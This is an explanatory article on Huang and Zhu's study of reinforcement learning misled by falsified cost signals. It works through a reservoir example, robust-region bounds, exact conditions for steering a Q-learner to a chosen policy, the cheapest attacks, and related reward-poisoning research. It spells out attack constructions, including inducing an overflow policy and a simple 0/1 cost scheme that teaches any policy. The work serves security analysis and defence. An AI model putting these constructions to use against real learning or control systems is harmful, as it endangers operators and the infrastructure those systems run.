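# Huang and Zhu on reinforcement learning misled by falsified cost signals

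## The learning agent and the attacker who falsifies its costs

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns how to act by trial and error. After each action the agent receives a number that scores the result, and over many trials it learns to choose the actions with the best long-run totals. Many researchers treat this number as a reward to maximise, while control engineers more often treat it as a cost to minimise. The two conventions differ only in sign. The number is the agent's only evidence of what its designers want, so anyone who can alter it can change what the agent learns.

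Huang and Zhu (2019), in *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning Under Adversarial Manipulations on Cost Signals*, asked how much an adversary can achieve by falsifying the costs given to Q-learning, one of the simplest reinforcement learning algorithms. They found that small falsifications cause only proportionately small errors in the agent's estimates. The true costs therefore sit inside a "robust region", a range of falsifications too small to make the agent learn a given wrong policy. Larger falsifications make the agent learn the attacker's policy if and only if the false costs satisfy a set of linear inequalities. An attacker who can change every cost can always satisfy them, and in some systems changing the costs in a single state is enough.

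Huang and Zhu, both at New York University, worked on the security of control systems, in which software operates machinery such as vehicles, drones and dams through sensors and actuators. They posted the paper online on 24 June 2019, revised it that August, and published it at GameSec, a conference on game theory and security held in Stockholm from 30 October to 1 November. The proceedings, Alpcan, Vorobeychik and colleagues' *Decision and Game Theory for Security* (2019), contain 32 papers selected from 47 submissions, with an emphasis on critical infrastructure. Huang and Zhu then extended the work in a book chapter, which they circulated in 2020 and published in Kamhoua, Kiekintveld and colleagues' *Game Theory and Machine Learning for Cyber Security* (2021). The chapter adds an analysis of temporal-difference learning, a method for estimating the long-run cost of a fixed policy.

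The paper includes an attacker because it deals with security. Others had already studied rewards that go wrong by accident, through faulty sensors or software bugs. Behzadan and Munir (2018), in *The Faults in Our π*s*, had distinguished research on safe reinforcement learning, which tries to stop an agent from learning behaviour that breaks a stated rule, from research on security, which assumes that somebody is trying to make the system fail. In their example, an adversary who tampers with a vehicle's sensor input can force it into a collision even if its driving policy is provably safe.

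### States, costs and Q-learning

The agent's world has a finite number of states and actions. At each step the agent observes the current state i, takes an action a and incurs a cost c(i, a). The world then moves to state j with probability p(i, j, a), which depends only on the present state and action. This is a Markov decision process. A policy, w, assigns one action to each state.

The agent tries to minimise its total cost over infinitely many steps. To keep that total finite, later costs must count for less, so a cost t steps ahead is multiplied by β^t, where the discount factor β is between 0 and 1. With β = 0.8, a cost ten steps ahead counts for about a tenth of its original amount, and a cost of 1 at every step adds up to 5.

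The Q-value of an action in a state is the expected discounted cost of taking that action now and acting optimally afterwards. The Q-values satisfy one equation for each pair of state and action:

Q(i, a) = c(i, a) + β Σⱼ p(i, j, a) min_b Q(j, b)

The first term is the immediate cost. The sum takes the Q-value of the best action in each possible next state j, min_b Q(j, b), and weights it by the probability of reaching j. Choosing the action with the lowest Q-value in every state gives the optimal policy w*.

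Solving these equations directly requires the transition probabilities, which the agent usually lacks. Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989, estimates the Q-values from experience alone. The agent keeps a table with one estimate per pair of state and action. When it takes action a in state i, incurs the cost and lands in state j, it revises that entry:

Qₙ₊₁(i, a) = Qₙ(i, a) + αₙ [ c(i, a) + β min_b Qₙ(j, b) − Qₙ(i, a) ]

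The first two terms in the brackets add the cost just incurred to the discounted value of the best action in the state just reached, according to the current table. This sum is a fresh estimate, and subtracting the old estimate from it gives the error. The step size αₙ, between 0 and 1, sets how much of that error the agent corrects in one update. For example, if the old estimates are all zero, the step size is 0.5 and the cost is 30, the updated table entry is 15.

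In *Q-Learning*, Watkins and Dayan (1992) proved that the estimates converge to the true Q-values with probability 1 under certain conditions. These conditions don't require the costs to be true, but the rewards or costs must be bounded, the agent must keep trying every action in every state indefinitely, and the table must hold a separate entry for each state-action pair. The step sizes must also shrink slowly enough that their sum is infinite, so that the agent can correct any initial error, but fast enough that the sum of their squares is finite, so that random fluctuations die out.

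### A reservoir with one valve

Huang and Zhu illustrate their results with a small hydroelectric reservoir. Water flows in from a river or another dam and can leave through a turbine, which generates electricity, or through a second outlet, which does not. The agent controls only the turbine valve, which action a1 shuts and action a2 opens. States 1, 2 and 3 are the full, medium and minimum water levels, and β is 0.8. Huang and Zhu invented the numbers for this example. A negative cost represents income from electricity, and the large cost of shutting the valve on a full reservoir represents the danger of an overflow.

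| Level now | Valve | True cost c | Next level full | Next level medium | Next level minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, full | a1, shut | 30 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2, medium | a1, shut | 6 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 3, minimum | a1, shut | 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 1, full | a2, open | −5 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 |
| 2, medium | a2, open | −10 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| 3, minimum | a2, open | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The six Q-value equations depend on one another, so they must be solved together. Each entry can then be checked using the best value in each state. If the agent shuts the valve on a full reservoir, it incurs a cost of 30 and the reservoir certainly stays full. Its best action from there is to open the valve, which has a Q-value of −26.61, so Q(1, a1) = 30 + 0.8 × (−26.61) = 8.71. Shutting the valve at the medium level can lead to two levels, so the calculation averages their best values, weighted by probability: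 6 + 0.8 × (0.6 × (−26.61) + 0.4 × (−27.19)) = −15.47.

| Level | Q* with valve shut (a1) | Q* with valve open (a2) | Optimal action w* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, full | 8.71 | −26.61 | open |
| 2, medium | −15.47 | −27.19 | open |
| 3, minimum | −19.12 | −15.30 | shut |

The optimal policy is therefore to open the valve at the full and medium levels and to shut it at the minimum. In the bottom row, both actions have zero immediate cost, so the choice depends only on future costs. Shutting the valve gives the water a 60 per cent chance of rising to a level where it can earn money, whereas opening it keeps the reservoir at the minimum for another step. Choosing the wrong action at the minimum level adds only 3.82 to the cost, compared with 35.32 when the reservoir is full.

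### The attacker's aims, means and knowledge

In Huang and Zhu's model, the attacker changes only the cost signal, so the agent receives a falsified cost c̃ instead of the true cost c. The agent still observes the true state, its actions still take effect, and the water behaves as before.

Huang and Zhu give the example of a drone that learns to fly to a target and computes its cost from its distance to the target, as measured by GPS. An attacker who broadcasts counterfeit GPS signals makes the drone compute the wrong distance, and so the wrong cost, without touching the learning software. The example fits the model only if the drone gets its state from some other instrument. If it also locates itself by GPS, its state is false too, and Huang and Zhu class that as a different kind of attack, on the sensors. A cleaner example is a cost that a remote supervisor sends over a network and an intruder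 rewrites on the way.

The attacker may have either of two aims. One is plain damage: to make the true discounted cost of the agent's learned policy as high as possible, after subtracting the expense of the attack. The other, which occupies most of the paper, is to make the agent learn a particular target policy w†. Here the attacker maximises

1[w(c̃) = w†] − AttackCost(c̃)

where w(c̃) is the policy that the agent learns from the false costs, and the first term is 1 if that policy is the target and 0 if it is not. This objective gives no partial credit. A policy that matches the target in every state but one scores nothing, and a success is worth having only if it costs the attacker less than one unit. Huang and Zhu leave the measure of expense open. It could be the accumulated distance between true and false costs, or simply the number of signals that the attacker changes.

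The attacker's means may also be limited. The attacker might be able to change each cost only up to some maximum amount, only flip the sign of a cost at certain moments, or tamper with signals only in some states. In the last case, the model assigns an infinite expense to tampering in any other state.

Huang and Zhu distinguish four levels of attacker knowledge. An omniscient attacker knows the transition probabilities, the true cost of every action in every state, and the whole history of states and actions. This is more than the agent knows. A peer attacker has the same information as the agent, which is the states, actions and true costs so far. An ignorant attacker sees only the stream of cost signals, and a blind attacker sees nothing.

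In the reservoir example, the differences between these attackers matter less than their names suggest. A peer attacker who watches for long enough can tabulate the costs and estimate the transition probabilities from how often each level follows another, and so comes close to omniscience. Even the ignorant attacker has some power, because almost all the true costs in the example are different. A rule such as "replace 30 with −20" changes the cost of exactly one action in one state, although the attacker doesn't know that 30 is the cost of a shut valve when the reservoir is full. This attacker cannot treat the two actions at the minimum level differently, however, because both cost 0. A blind attacker who reports the same cost for everything leaves all actions tied, which destroys the agent's learning but doesn't steer it toward any particular policy.

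The paper's main results on steering the agent use the transition probabilities, so they apply to the attacker with the most knowledge. In a later survey, *Reinforcement Learning for Feedback-Enabled Cyber Resilience*, Huang, Huang and Zhu (2021) accordingly describe the 2019 paper's attacker as omniscient.

### Consistent falsification

To keep the mathematics tractable, Huang and Zhu also assume that the agent receives the same false cost every time it takes a given action in a given state. For example, if it receives a cost of −20 the first time it shuts the valve on a full reservoir, it receives −20 every time. The false costs then form a fixed table of the same shape as the true one, with six entries for the reservoir, and the only change to the Q-learning update is that c̃(i, a) replaces c(i, a).

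A single false cost can do a great deal of harm. If the attacker reports −20 instead of 30 for shutting the valve on a full reservoir, and leaves the other five costs alone, an agent that keeps the valve shut there appears to incur a cost of −20 at every step forever. This gives a Q-value of −20 / (1 − 0.8) = −100, far better than any alternative, while the true discounted cost of the same behaviour is 30 / (1 − 0.8) = 150. Solving the equations again with the false cost shows that the agent will also shut the valve at the medium level, where the attacker changed nothing, because that is now the quickest way to a full reservoir. The false cost affects other states because the update rule uses the estimates for the states that may follow each state to update that state's own estimate.

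Huang and Zhu call consistent attacks "stealthy" and describe them as hard to detect, which is reasonable from the agent's side. If the same action in the same state cost 30 one day and −20 the next, the contradiction would be a clue. A consistent attack produces no such contradictions. A reservoir with different economics and no attacker would generate exactly the same data, and an agent that starts with no knowledge of the costs cannot tell the two apart.

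Unlike the agent, an operator who set the cost of an overflow at 30 will recognise a report of −20 as false the first time it appears. The definition of a stealthy attack sets no limit on the size of a falsification, so even a figure in the millions would count as stealthy if it never varied. Constancy can also reveal an attack, because Watkins and Dayan allow rewards to vary at random around an average, as real measurements usually do, and a figure that never moved would look suspicious on a noisy channel. "Consistent" would describe these attacks more accurately than "stealthy". Whether such an attack stays hidden depends on what else the operator can check the reported costs against, such as a second meter, a schedule of known costs or the sight of a shut valve on a full reservoir. Huang and colleagues list detecting and removing corrupted feedback among the possible defences, but against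 a consistent attack this requires a reference from outside the cost signal.

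## How far a false cost can move what the agent learns

### Why the estimates still converge

In *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning Under Adversarial Manipulations on Cost Signals*, Huang and Zhu prove that an agent's estimates still converge with probability 1 if the falsification is consistent, the false costs are bounded and the step sizes shrink in the usual way. The estimates converge to Q̃*, the Q-values of a reservoir whose true costs are c̃. The false costs in the reservoir example are bounded because they come from a fixed table of six entries.

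The proof depends on what happens when the agent's whole table goes through the Q-value equations at once. Let F̃(Q) be the new table that comes from putting an old table Q into the right-hand side:

F̃(Q)(i, a) = c̃(i, a) + β Σⱼ p(i, j, a) min_b Q(j, b)

Q̃* is the table that F̃ leaves unchanged. If the entries of any two tables differ by at most d, their lowest entries in each state also differ by at most d, and so do the averages of those lowest entries over the possible next states. F̃ multiplies these averages by β and adds the cost c̃(i, a), which is the same for both tables, so the results differ by at most βd. With β = 0.8, applying F̃ ten times reduces a difference of 100 to less than 11.

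Such a map is a contraction in the max norm, which measures a change by its largest single entry. Banach's fixed-point theorem guarantees that a contraction has exactly one fixed point and that applying the map repeatedly converges to that point from any starting table. Q-learning cannot apply F̃ exactly, because it samples one next state at a time instead of averaging over all of them. But the resulting random errors have mean zero, and the shrinking step sizes average them out.

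Q-learning can converge even when the falsification is inconsistent. Maity and Mitra (2024), in *Robust Q-Learning under Corrupted Rewards*, study an attacker who replaces the true rewards with probability ε at each step, drawing the false ones from a fixed distribution. Q-learning then converges to the Q-values for the average reward it receives, counting both true and false rewards. In a five-state example, they show that an attacker who rarely intervenes can still make the error arbitrarily large by increasing the false rewards in proportion to 1/ε.

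### The bound on Q-values

To find out how far Q̃* can lie from Q*, subtract the equations for the true costs from those for the false ones:

Q̃*(i, a) − Q*(i, a) = c̃(i, a) − c(i, a) + β Σⱼ p(i, j, a) [min_b Q̃*(j, b) − min_b Q*(j, b)]

Let δ be the largest change in any cost, and E the largest resulting change in any Q-value. The change in cost on the right is at most δ. The sum is at most E, for the same reason as before: lowest entries and their averages cannot differ by more than the tables themselves. No Q-value therefore changes by more than δ + βE. Since one of them changes by exactly E, it follows that E ≤ δ + βE, or

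‖Q̃* − Q*‖ ≤ ‖c̃ − c‖ / (1 − β)

For the reservoir, the factor 1/(1 − β) is 5.

The bound would not hold in general with a smaller factor. If the attacker adds 1 to all six costs, the agent incurs an extra cost of 1 at every step whatever it does, and every Q-value rises by exactly 5, the most the bound allows. The agent still learns the optimal policy, because it chooses actions by comparing their Q-values in each state, and these have all risen equally.

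Other falsifications can change the Q-values by much less than the bound allows. The earlier attack that reports −20 instead of 30 for shutting the valve on a full reservoir changes one cost by 50. The bound is therefore 250, but no Q-value moves by more than about 109. Huang and Zhu also tried 100 random falsifications of the reservoir's costs, and all the results lay within the bound, as the proof requires.

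### The robust region

In *Manipulating Reinforcement Learning*, Huang and Zhu (2020) show that a small falsification cannot cause a disproportionate change in the Q-values, a result they call "No Butterfly Effect". The policy is less stable because it depends only on which action has the lowest Q-value, so it can switch abruptly when two values cross.

Each policy has its own set of Q-tables, in which its action has the strictly lowest entry in every state. The sets of two different policies never overlap, but the distance between them is zero. For example, each policy's set includes a table with 0.99 for that policy's actions and 1 everywhere else. These two tables produce different policies, although no entry differs by more than 0.01, and this difference can be made arbitrarily small. Huang and Zhu call this counterintuitive and say it helps the attacker.

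This construction doesn't contradict the bound, which limits how far the Q-values can move from where they start. Its two tables start at the border, where the agent is almost indifferent between its actions. An attacker has to start from the true Q-values, Q*, so the relevant distance is from Q* to the target policy's set.

In the max norm, that distance is half the largest gap, where the gap in a state is how much worse the target action is than the best action in true Q-values. If every entry can move by at most d, the target action's entry can fall by d while the best action's entry rises by d, which closes a gap of up to 2d. This can happen in every state at once, so the largest gap determines the distance.

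The false costs must therefore move the Q-values by at least half the largest gap, and each unit of falsification moves them by at most 1/(1 − β). It follows that the agent cannot learn the target policy if every false cost lies within

(1 − β) × largest gap / 2

of the true one. This is the radius of the robust region.

For the reservoir, Huang and Zhu consider an attacker who wants the agent to shut the valve at the full level, open it at the medium level and shut it at the minimum, which would cause an overflow. This target differs from the optimal policy only at the full level, where the gap is 8.71 − (−26.61) = 35.32. The distance is half the gap, 17.66, and the radius is 0.2 × 17.66 = 3.532. An attacker who can't change any cost by more than 3.5 will never succeed. The paper doesn't state which norm it uses, but these figures fit the max norm. The Euclidean norm would give a distance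 of about 25.

The radius depends on the target. If the attacker wants the valve open at every level, the only gap is 3.82, at the minimum level, and the radius is just 0.38.

### How tight the radius is

A falsification larger than the radius may succeed, but Huang and Zhu do not calculate how large it has to be. The required size can be calculated from their figures, and for the overflow policy it is five times the radius.

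Suppose the attacker lowers the cost of shutting the valve on a full reservoir by δ and raises the other five costs by δ. The optimal policy incurs only the raised costs, so the best Q-value in every state rises by 5δ. For shutting the valve on a full reservoir, the immediate cost falls by δ but the discounted future cost rises by 0.8 × 5δ = 4δ, so its Q-value rises by 3δ. The gap between the two actions therefore shrinks by 2δ. It disappears at δ = 17.66, and just above that value the agent learns the overflow policy.

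To make the agent learn the overflow policy, the attacker must change at least one cost by more than 17.66. Starting from a full reservoir, the true discounted cost is 150 for the overflow policy and −26.61 for the optimal policy, a difference of 176.61. If no cost changes by more than δ, the apparent total for any fixed policy changes by at most 5δ. The attacker can therefore lower the overflow policy's apparent total by at most 5δ and raise the optimal policy's by at most 5δ, so 10δ must exceed 176.61. Huang and Zhu's exact condition for inducing a target policy gives the same threshold. The true costs fall short of that condition by 105.97, and each unit of falsification reduces the shortfall by at most 6, which gives 105.97 / 6 = 17.66.

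An attacker who can change only the cost of shutting the valve on a full reservoir needs an even larger change. He must lower that cost by more than 35.32, the entire gap, because he cannot make the alternative look worse. Huang and Zhu's example attacker can change a single cost by at most 3.5, about a tenth of what is needed.

The radius is so conservative here because it accounts for only one mistake. The gap is the extra cost of shutting the valve once and acting optimally afterwards. Under the overflow policy, however, the reservoir stays full and the agent shuts the valve at every step. The total loss is five times the gap, and the false costs have to offset all of it.

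The radius is exact when the mistake can happen only once. For example, suppose an agent chooses between states A and B at no immediate cost and then stays in the chosen state forever, at a cost of 0 per step in A and 1 per step in B. With β = 0.8, the Q-values of the two choices are 0 and 4. If the attacker wants the agent to choose B, the radius is (1 − 0.8) × 4/2 = 0.4. Suppose the attacker adds 0.4 to the cost of choosing A and of every step spent there, and subtracts 0.4 from the corresponding costs for B. The Q-value of choosing A then appears to be 0.4 + 0.8 × (0.4 × 5) = 2, and that of choosing B appears to be −0.4 + 0.8 × (0.6 × 5) = 2. The choices are tied, and any larger falsification of this kind makes the agent choose B. Therefore, no formula based only on the gap and the discount factor can give a larger radius that is safe for every problem. An operator who also knows the transition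 probabilities can often calculate a larger safe range for a particular system.

### Falsification that adapts to the agent

*Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2020) drops the assumption of consistency. Its attacker sees the agent's Q-table at every step and can use it to decide how to alter each reward, up to a limit Δ. The agent's estimates may never converge under such an attack.

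The bound still holds. The proof compares the attacked agent with two hypothetical agents that pass through the same states and take the same actions. One always receives the true cost plus Δ, and the other the true cost minus Δ. A higher cost or a higher old estimate never lowers the updated estimate, so the attacked agent's estimates always stay between those of the other two. Their estimates converge to Q* + Δ/(1 − β) and Q* − Δ/(1 − β), so in the long run the attacked agent's estimates stay in that range, even if they keep moving within it.

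Zhang and colleagues derive several thresholds from this. Below one of them, the attacker cannot make the target policy last. This threshold equals Huang and Zhu's robust radius, so the radius holds against adaptive attackers as well as consistent ones. A lower threshold is based on the smallest gap between the best and second-best actions in any state. Below it, the agent eventually learns the optimal policy despite the attack.

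They also give a size above which an attack certainly can succeed, and a consistent attack is enough. The attacker first designs a false Q-table, lowering the entries for the target actions by slightly more than half the largest gap and raising the others by the same amount. He then works backwards to the costs that would produce it. Since each cost equals a Q-value minus β times an average of other Q-values, changing the Q-values by d changes the costs by at most (1 + β)d. The sufficient size is therefore (1 + β)/2 times the largest gap. For the reservoir and the overflow policy, the figures are:

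| Largest change to any cost | Formula | Reservoir |
|---|---|---|
| Below this, the agent learns the optimal policy | (1 − β) × smallest gap / 2 | 0.38 |
| Below this, no attack can make the overflow policy last | (1 − β) × largest gap / 2 | 3.53 |
| Above this, some consistent attack works | calculated from the reservoir's costs and transitions | 17.66 |
| Above this, Zhang and colleagues' construction works | (1 + β) × largest gap / 2 | 31.79 |

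Ma, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Policy Poisoning in Batch Reinforcement Learning and Control*, had already found the factors (1 − β)/2 and (1 + β)/2 for an agent that learns from stored data whose rewards an attacker has altered. The two limits differ by a factor of (1 + β)/(1 − β), which is 9 for the reservoir and grows as β approaches 1. So when the agent looks far ahead, the gap alone is a poor guide to how strong an attack must be.

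Zhang and colleagues criticise consistent attacks, including Huang and Zhu's, for being slow. Their example is a chain of states with a goal at the right end. The attacker wants the agent to move right in every state except the leftmost, where it should walk into the wall. The agent can learn this exception only by visiting the leftmost state, but the rest of the target policy leads it away from there. In the experiments the agent chose a random action 10 per cent of the time, so an agent following the target policy moved left on only 5 per cent of steps. At that rate, each extra state in the chain multiplies the expected time to reach the wall by about 19. An adaptive attacker can first lure the agent to the left, teach it the action at the wall, and then teach it the rest of the policy from left to right.

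In runs of 100,000 steps on a five-state chain, the agent's policy differed from the target on an average of 9,430 steps under a consistent attack with a limit of 0.2, and on about 30 under an adaptive attack with a limit of 1. Raising the limit to 1 for consistent attacks also helped them only a little, even when Zhang and colleagues used another learning algorithm to search for the best ones. At a limit of 0.1, the adaptive attacks did no better than the consistent ones. On chains of 3 to 12 states, with a limit of 2, the number of steps on which the policy differed from the target grew roughly exponentially with chain length for consistent attacks and linearly for adaptive ones.

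The theory behind this contrast assumes that the adaptive attacker knows the environment, sees the agent's Q-table and has a limit high enough never to constrain it. The proof that the number of steps grows only polynomially applies to grid worlds with episodes of moderate length, and it requires that the number of states where the attacker wants a particular action grow no faster than the logarithm of the total number of states. The exponential figure for consistent attacks is an upper bound, supported by the chain example, so some consistent attacks may be fast. The overflow attack avoids the chain's difficulty because shutting the valve on a full reservoir keeps the agent in the state the attacker cares about. The criticism doesn't affect Huang and Zhu's limits, which concern what the agent eventually learns, not how long an attack takes.

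Other work limits how often the attacker can falsify rewards, rather than by how much. Maity and Mitra (2025), in *Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous Q-learning with Near-Optimal Rates*, allow false rewards of any size, but only with probability ε at each step, where ε is below one half. Their modified algorithm estimates each reward from its whole history, clipping extreme values to a cutoff before averaging. An error of order √ε remains however long the algorithm trains, and they prove that no algorithm can avoid an error of that order. Their guarantee weakens if the agent rarely tries some of its actions. Maity and Mitra (2026), in *Robust Asynchronous Q-Learning under Reward and State Corruption via Batching*, remove this weakness by collecting experience in large batches and updating the table once per batch. Both methods rely on most observations being true, but a consistent attacker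 can falsify every observation of a given action in a given state, leaving no true ones to average.

### Estimating the cost of a fixed policy

For temporal-difference learning too, Huang and Zhu proved in their 2020 chapter that consistent falsification shifts the estimated costs by at most 1/(1 − β) times its own size, in a norm that gives more weight to the states the policy visits more often. The bound is the same for every value of λ, the setting that controls how strongly each new error corrects the estimates for states visited earlier. In their example, a random walk over 20 states, raising the cost of the last state from 1 to 20 also distorted the estimates for other states. The protection again depends on limiting the size of the falsification. *Adversarially-Robust TD Learning with Markovian Data* (Maity and Mitra, 2025) showed that an attacker who attacks rarely but without such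 a limit can drive the standard algorithm to any estimates the attacker chooses. Maity and Mitra's robust version keeps the extra mean squared error proportional to ε, and they proved that no algorithm can eliminate that term.

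## The conditions for steering the agent to a chosen policy

Outside the robust region, whether an attack succeeds depends on which costs the attacker changes and in which direction. *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning Under Adversarial Manipulations on Cost Signals* gives an exact condition for success, based on the map from each table of false costs c̃ to the Q-values Q̃* that the agent learns from it.

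### From false costs to Q-values and back

The map is one-to-one, because rearranging the Q-value equations gives the only costs that could have produced a given table Q:

c̃(i, a) = Q(i, a) − β Σⱼ p(i, j, a) min_b Q(j, b)

An attacker who can set every cost can therefore choose any Q-table, and with it any policy. Ma and colleagues proved that an attacker who can rewrite all the stored rewards can likewise teach any policy to an agent that learns from stored data.

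In the forward direction, the map is linear as long as the policy stays the same. Suppose the agent currently learns policy w and the attacker adds h(i, a) to each cost. If the policy doesn't change, Q(i, a) changes by

h(i, a) + β P_iaᵀ (I − βP_w)⁻¹ h_w

Here h_w lists the amount added in each state to the cost of the action that w takes there. P_ia lists the probabilities of each next state after action a in state i, P_w collects these probabilities for the actions of w, and I is the identity matrix. The inverse matrix's entry for states i and j is the expected number of times that an agent starting in i and following w will be in j, with later visits discounted. Multiplying the inverse matrix by h_w gives the discounted total of the additions that the agent will incur. A change to the cost of an action that w doesn't take affects only that action's Q-value.

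The map bends where two actions tie and the policy changes. The reservoir shows this when the attacker lowers only the cost of shutting the valve on a full reservoir, which is truly 30:

| False cost of shutting the valve when full | Policy learned (full, medium, minimum) | Fall in the best Q-value at the medium level per unit of further reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Above −5.32 | open, open, shut | 0 |
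| Between −13.52 and −5.32 | shut, open, shut | 1.43 |
| Below −13.52 | shut, shut, shut | 3.53 |

An attacker who wants the overflow policy (shut, open, shut) has to keep the false cost in the middle range. The value of −20 in the earlier example overshoots it.

### The exact condition

To test whether the false costs produce the target policy w†, suppose that the agent always follows w†. Let V(i) be its discounted false cost starting from state i. In matrix form,

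V = (I − βP_w†)⁻¹ c̃_w†

where c̃_w† lists the false costs of the target actions. Now suppose that the agent takes some other action a once in state i and then returns to w†. Its total is c̃(i, a) + β Σⱼ p(i, j, a) V(j). The agent learns w† if and only if every such deviation costs more than V(i), that is, if

c̃(i, a) > V(i) − β Σⱼ p(i, j, a) V(j)

for every state i and every action a other than w†(i). Huang and Zhu write the right-hand side as (1ᵢ − βP_ia)ᵀ (I − βP_w†)⁻¹ c̃_w†. The vector 1ᵢ has a 1 in position i and zeros elsewhere, so it picks out V(i), while βP_ia gives the discounted average of V over the next states.

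The condition is necessary because, if the agent learns w†, the cost of each deviation is the Q-value of the other action, which must be higher than V(i). It is sufficient because, when the inequalities hold, V and the deviation costs together solve the Q-value equations. Those equations have only one solution, so the agent learns these values. The attacker therefore needs to check only single deviations, even though a rival policy could differ in many states. With 20 states and two actions, the attacker checks 20 inequalities instead of comparing the chosen policy with more than a million others.

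Huang and Zhu work through a target that shuts the valve at the full level and opens it at the medium and minimum levels. They set the false costs of these three actions to 3, 2 and 1. An agent following the target stays at the full level forever, so V(1) = 3/0.2 = 15. It also stays at the minimum level forever, so V(3) = 1/0.2 = 5, and solving the equation for the medium level gives V(2) = 7.14. The cost of each remaining action must exceed a threshold, and Huang and Zhu add a margin of 1:

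| Level | Other action | Threshold | With margin 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | open | 15 − 0.8 × (0.3 × 15 + 0.7 × 7.14) = 7.40 | 8.40 |
| Medium | shut | 7.14 − 0.8 × (0.6 × 15 + 0.4 × 7.14) = −2.34 | −1.34 |
| Minimum | shut | 5 − 0.8 × (0.1 × 15 + 0.5 × 7.14 + 0.4 × 5) = −0.66 | 0.34 |

The paper prints 10.86 where the formula gives 8.40. The error doesn't change the policy the agent learns, because both values are above 7.40.

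An even simpler attack follows from the condition. If the attacker reports a cost of 0 for every target action, V is 0 everywhere and the other actions only need positive costs. The attacker can therefore teach the agent any policy in any environment by reporting 0 for the target action and 1 for any other. This requires seeing the agent's states and actions, but not knowing the transition probabilities or the true costs. That knowledge matters to an attacker who wants to change the costs as little as possible, or who cannot change all of them.

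### Inverse reinforcement learning and shaping

The same condition appears in inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to infer an agent's rewards from its behaviour, assuming the agent behaves optimally. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, characterised all the rewards for which a given policy is optimal. Their condition also compares the policy with single deviations, but it allows ties. *Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that making the inequality strict makes the policy the only optimal one, which is what the attacker wants. Huang and Zhu do not mention the connection.

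Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu (2023), in *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give an explicit formula for these rewards, extending earlier work by Metelli and colleagues. Written for costs, it is

c̃(i, a) = V(i) − β Σⱼ p(i, j, a) V(j) + ζ(i, a)

where V can be any set of numbers, one per state, and ζ is a penalty that is zero for the target actions and positive for all others. This formula describes every successful attack. In the worked example, ζ is 1 for each action outside the target. Ng and Russell treated the abundance of solutions as a problem, since many different rewards explain the same behaviour. For an attacker, it means a wide choice of false costs.

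The terms in V also explain why a large falsification can have no effect on the policy. They have the same form as the additions used in reward shaping, a technique that alters rewards to speed up learning. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) assigns an arbitrary number Φ, called a potential, to each state and proves that adding differences in potential preserves the optimal policy. For costs, this means adding Φ(i) − β Σⱼ p(i, j, a) Φ(j) to c(i, a). Every Q-value in state i then rises by Φ(i), so the ranking of the actions stays the same.

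For example, let Φ be 1,000 at the full level and 0 elsewhere. The cost of opening the valve on a full reservoir rises from −5 to 755, and the cost of shutting it at the medium level falls from 6 to −474, but the agent still learns the optimal policy. The largest change, 760, is 43 times the 17.66 needed to steer the agent to the overflow policy when the attacker changes the costs in the right direction.

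Ng and colleagues also proved that no other kind of change is safe in every environment, except multiplying all rewards by a positive number. Other changes may still be harmless in a particular environment. For example, raising the cost of shutting the valve on a full reservoir from 30 to a million does not change the policy, because the agent already avoids that action.

Ma and colleagues give an example in which shaping and an attack change the rewards by the same amount. Their agent moves between two states and earns a reward of 1 for staying and 0 for moving. Shaping lowers all four rewards by 1, and the agent still prefers to stay. The attack lowers the two rewards for staying by 1 and raises the two for moving by 1, and the agent learns to move.

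### The cheapest attack

Each inequality in the condition is linear in the false costs, so any weighted average of two successful tables of false costs also succeeds. If the attacker wants to minimize the distance between c̃ and c, finding the best attack is a convex program. Any local minimum of such a program is also a global minimum, and standard software can solve it. The inequalities are strict, however, so the attacker can always reduce the distance a little more by moving closer to a tie. Ma and colleagues avoid this by requiring the target action to be better than every other action by a fixed margin.

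The best attack depends on how the attacker measures expense. For the overflow policy, the limit on the largest single change is again 17.66, and solving the program with the reservoir's true costs gives the limits for two other measures. A successful attack must slightly exceed them:

| Measure of expense | Limit | Changes at the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Largest single change | 17.66 | Lower the cost of shutting the valve when full and raise the other five |
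| Square root of the sum of squared changes | 30.84 | Lower the cost of shutting the valve when full by 27.31 and raise four others by 3.51 to 8.81 |
| Sum of the sizes of all changes | 35.32 | Lower only the cost of shutting the valve when full |

If the attacker instead minimises the number of costs he changes, the problem is no longer convex, because averaging two attacks that each change a different cost gives an attack that changes both. He has to search through combinations of entries, and their number doubles with each additional entry. The reservoir has only 63 combinations, but a table with 100 entries has about 10³⁰. Minimising the total size of the changes is a practical substitute because it tends to leave most entries unchanged. Ma and colleagues found such sparse attacks in their experiments.

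Their program for stored data has the same structure. The agent first estimates the transition probabilities and the average reward for each state and action, then computes the best policy for those estimates. The attacker can alter each stored reward separately, but Ma and colleagues proved that the attacker can always achieve the smallest possible change by shifting all the rewards for a given state and action by the same amount. Such a shift preserves any natural variation in those rewards.

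In one of their grid-world experiments, the agent could reach a nearby goal with a reward of 1 or a more distant goal with a reward of 2, and each step had a reward of −1. The optimal route led to the nearby goal. The attack redirected the agent to the distant goal with changes to the rewards of size 0.38, compared with 11.09 for the original rewards. Both sizes are the square root of the sum of squares.

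### An attacker who controls only some states

If the attacker can falsify costs only in some states, the convex program still applies, with the costs in all other states fixed at their true values, but it may have no solution. Huang and Zhu's Theorem 3 identifies cases where a solution exists whatever the true costs are.

The attacker cannot change the costs in states he doesn't control, but he can change their thresholds. Each threshold depends on V, which depends on the false costs of the target actions in the states he controls. The matrix H describes this dependence. It has a row for each non-target action in each uncontrolled state and a column for each controlled state. Each entry is how much that row's threshold rises when the attacker adds 1 to the cost of the target action in that column's state.

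Each entry equals the expected discounted number of visits to the controlled state if the agent follows the target policy, minus the number if it first takes the other action. If an entry is negative, deviating brings the agent to the controlled state more often, so making that state look costly discourages the deviation.

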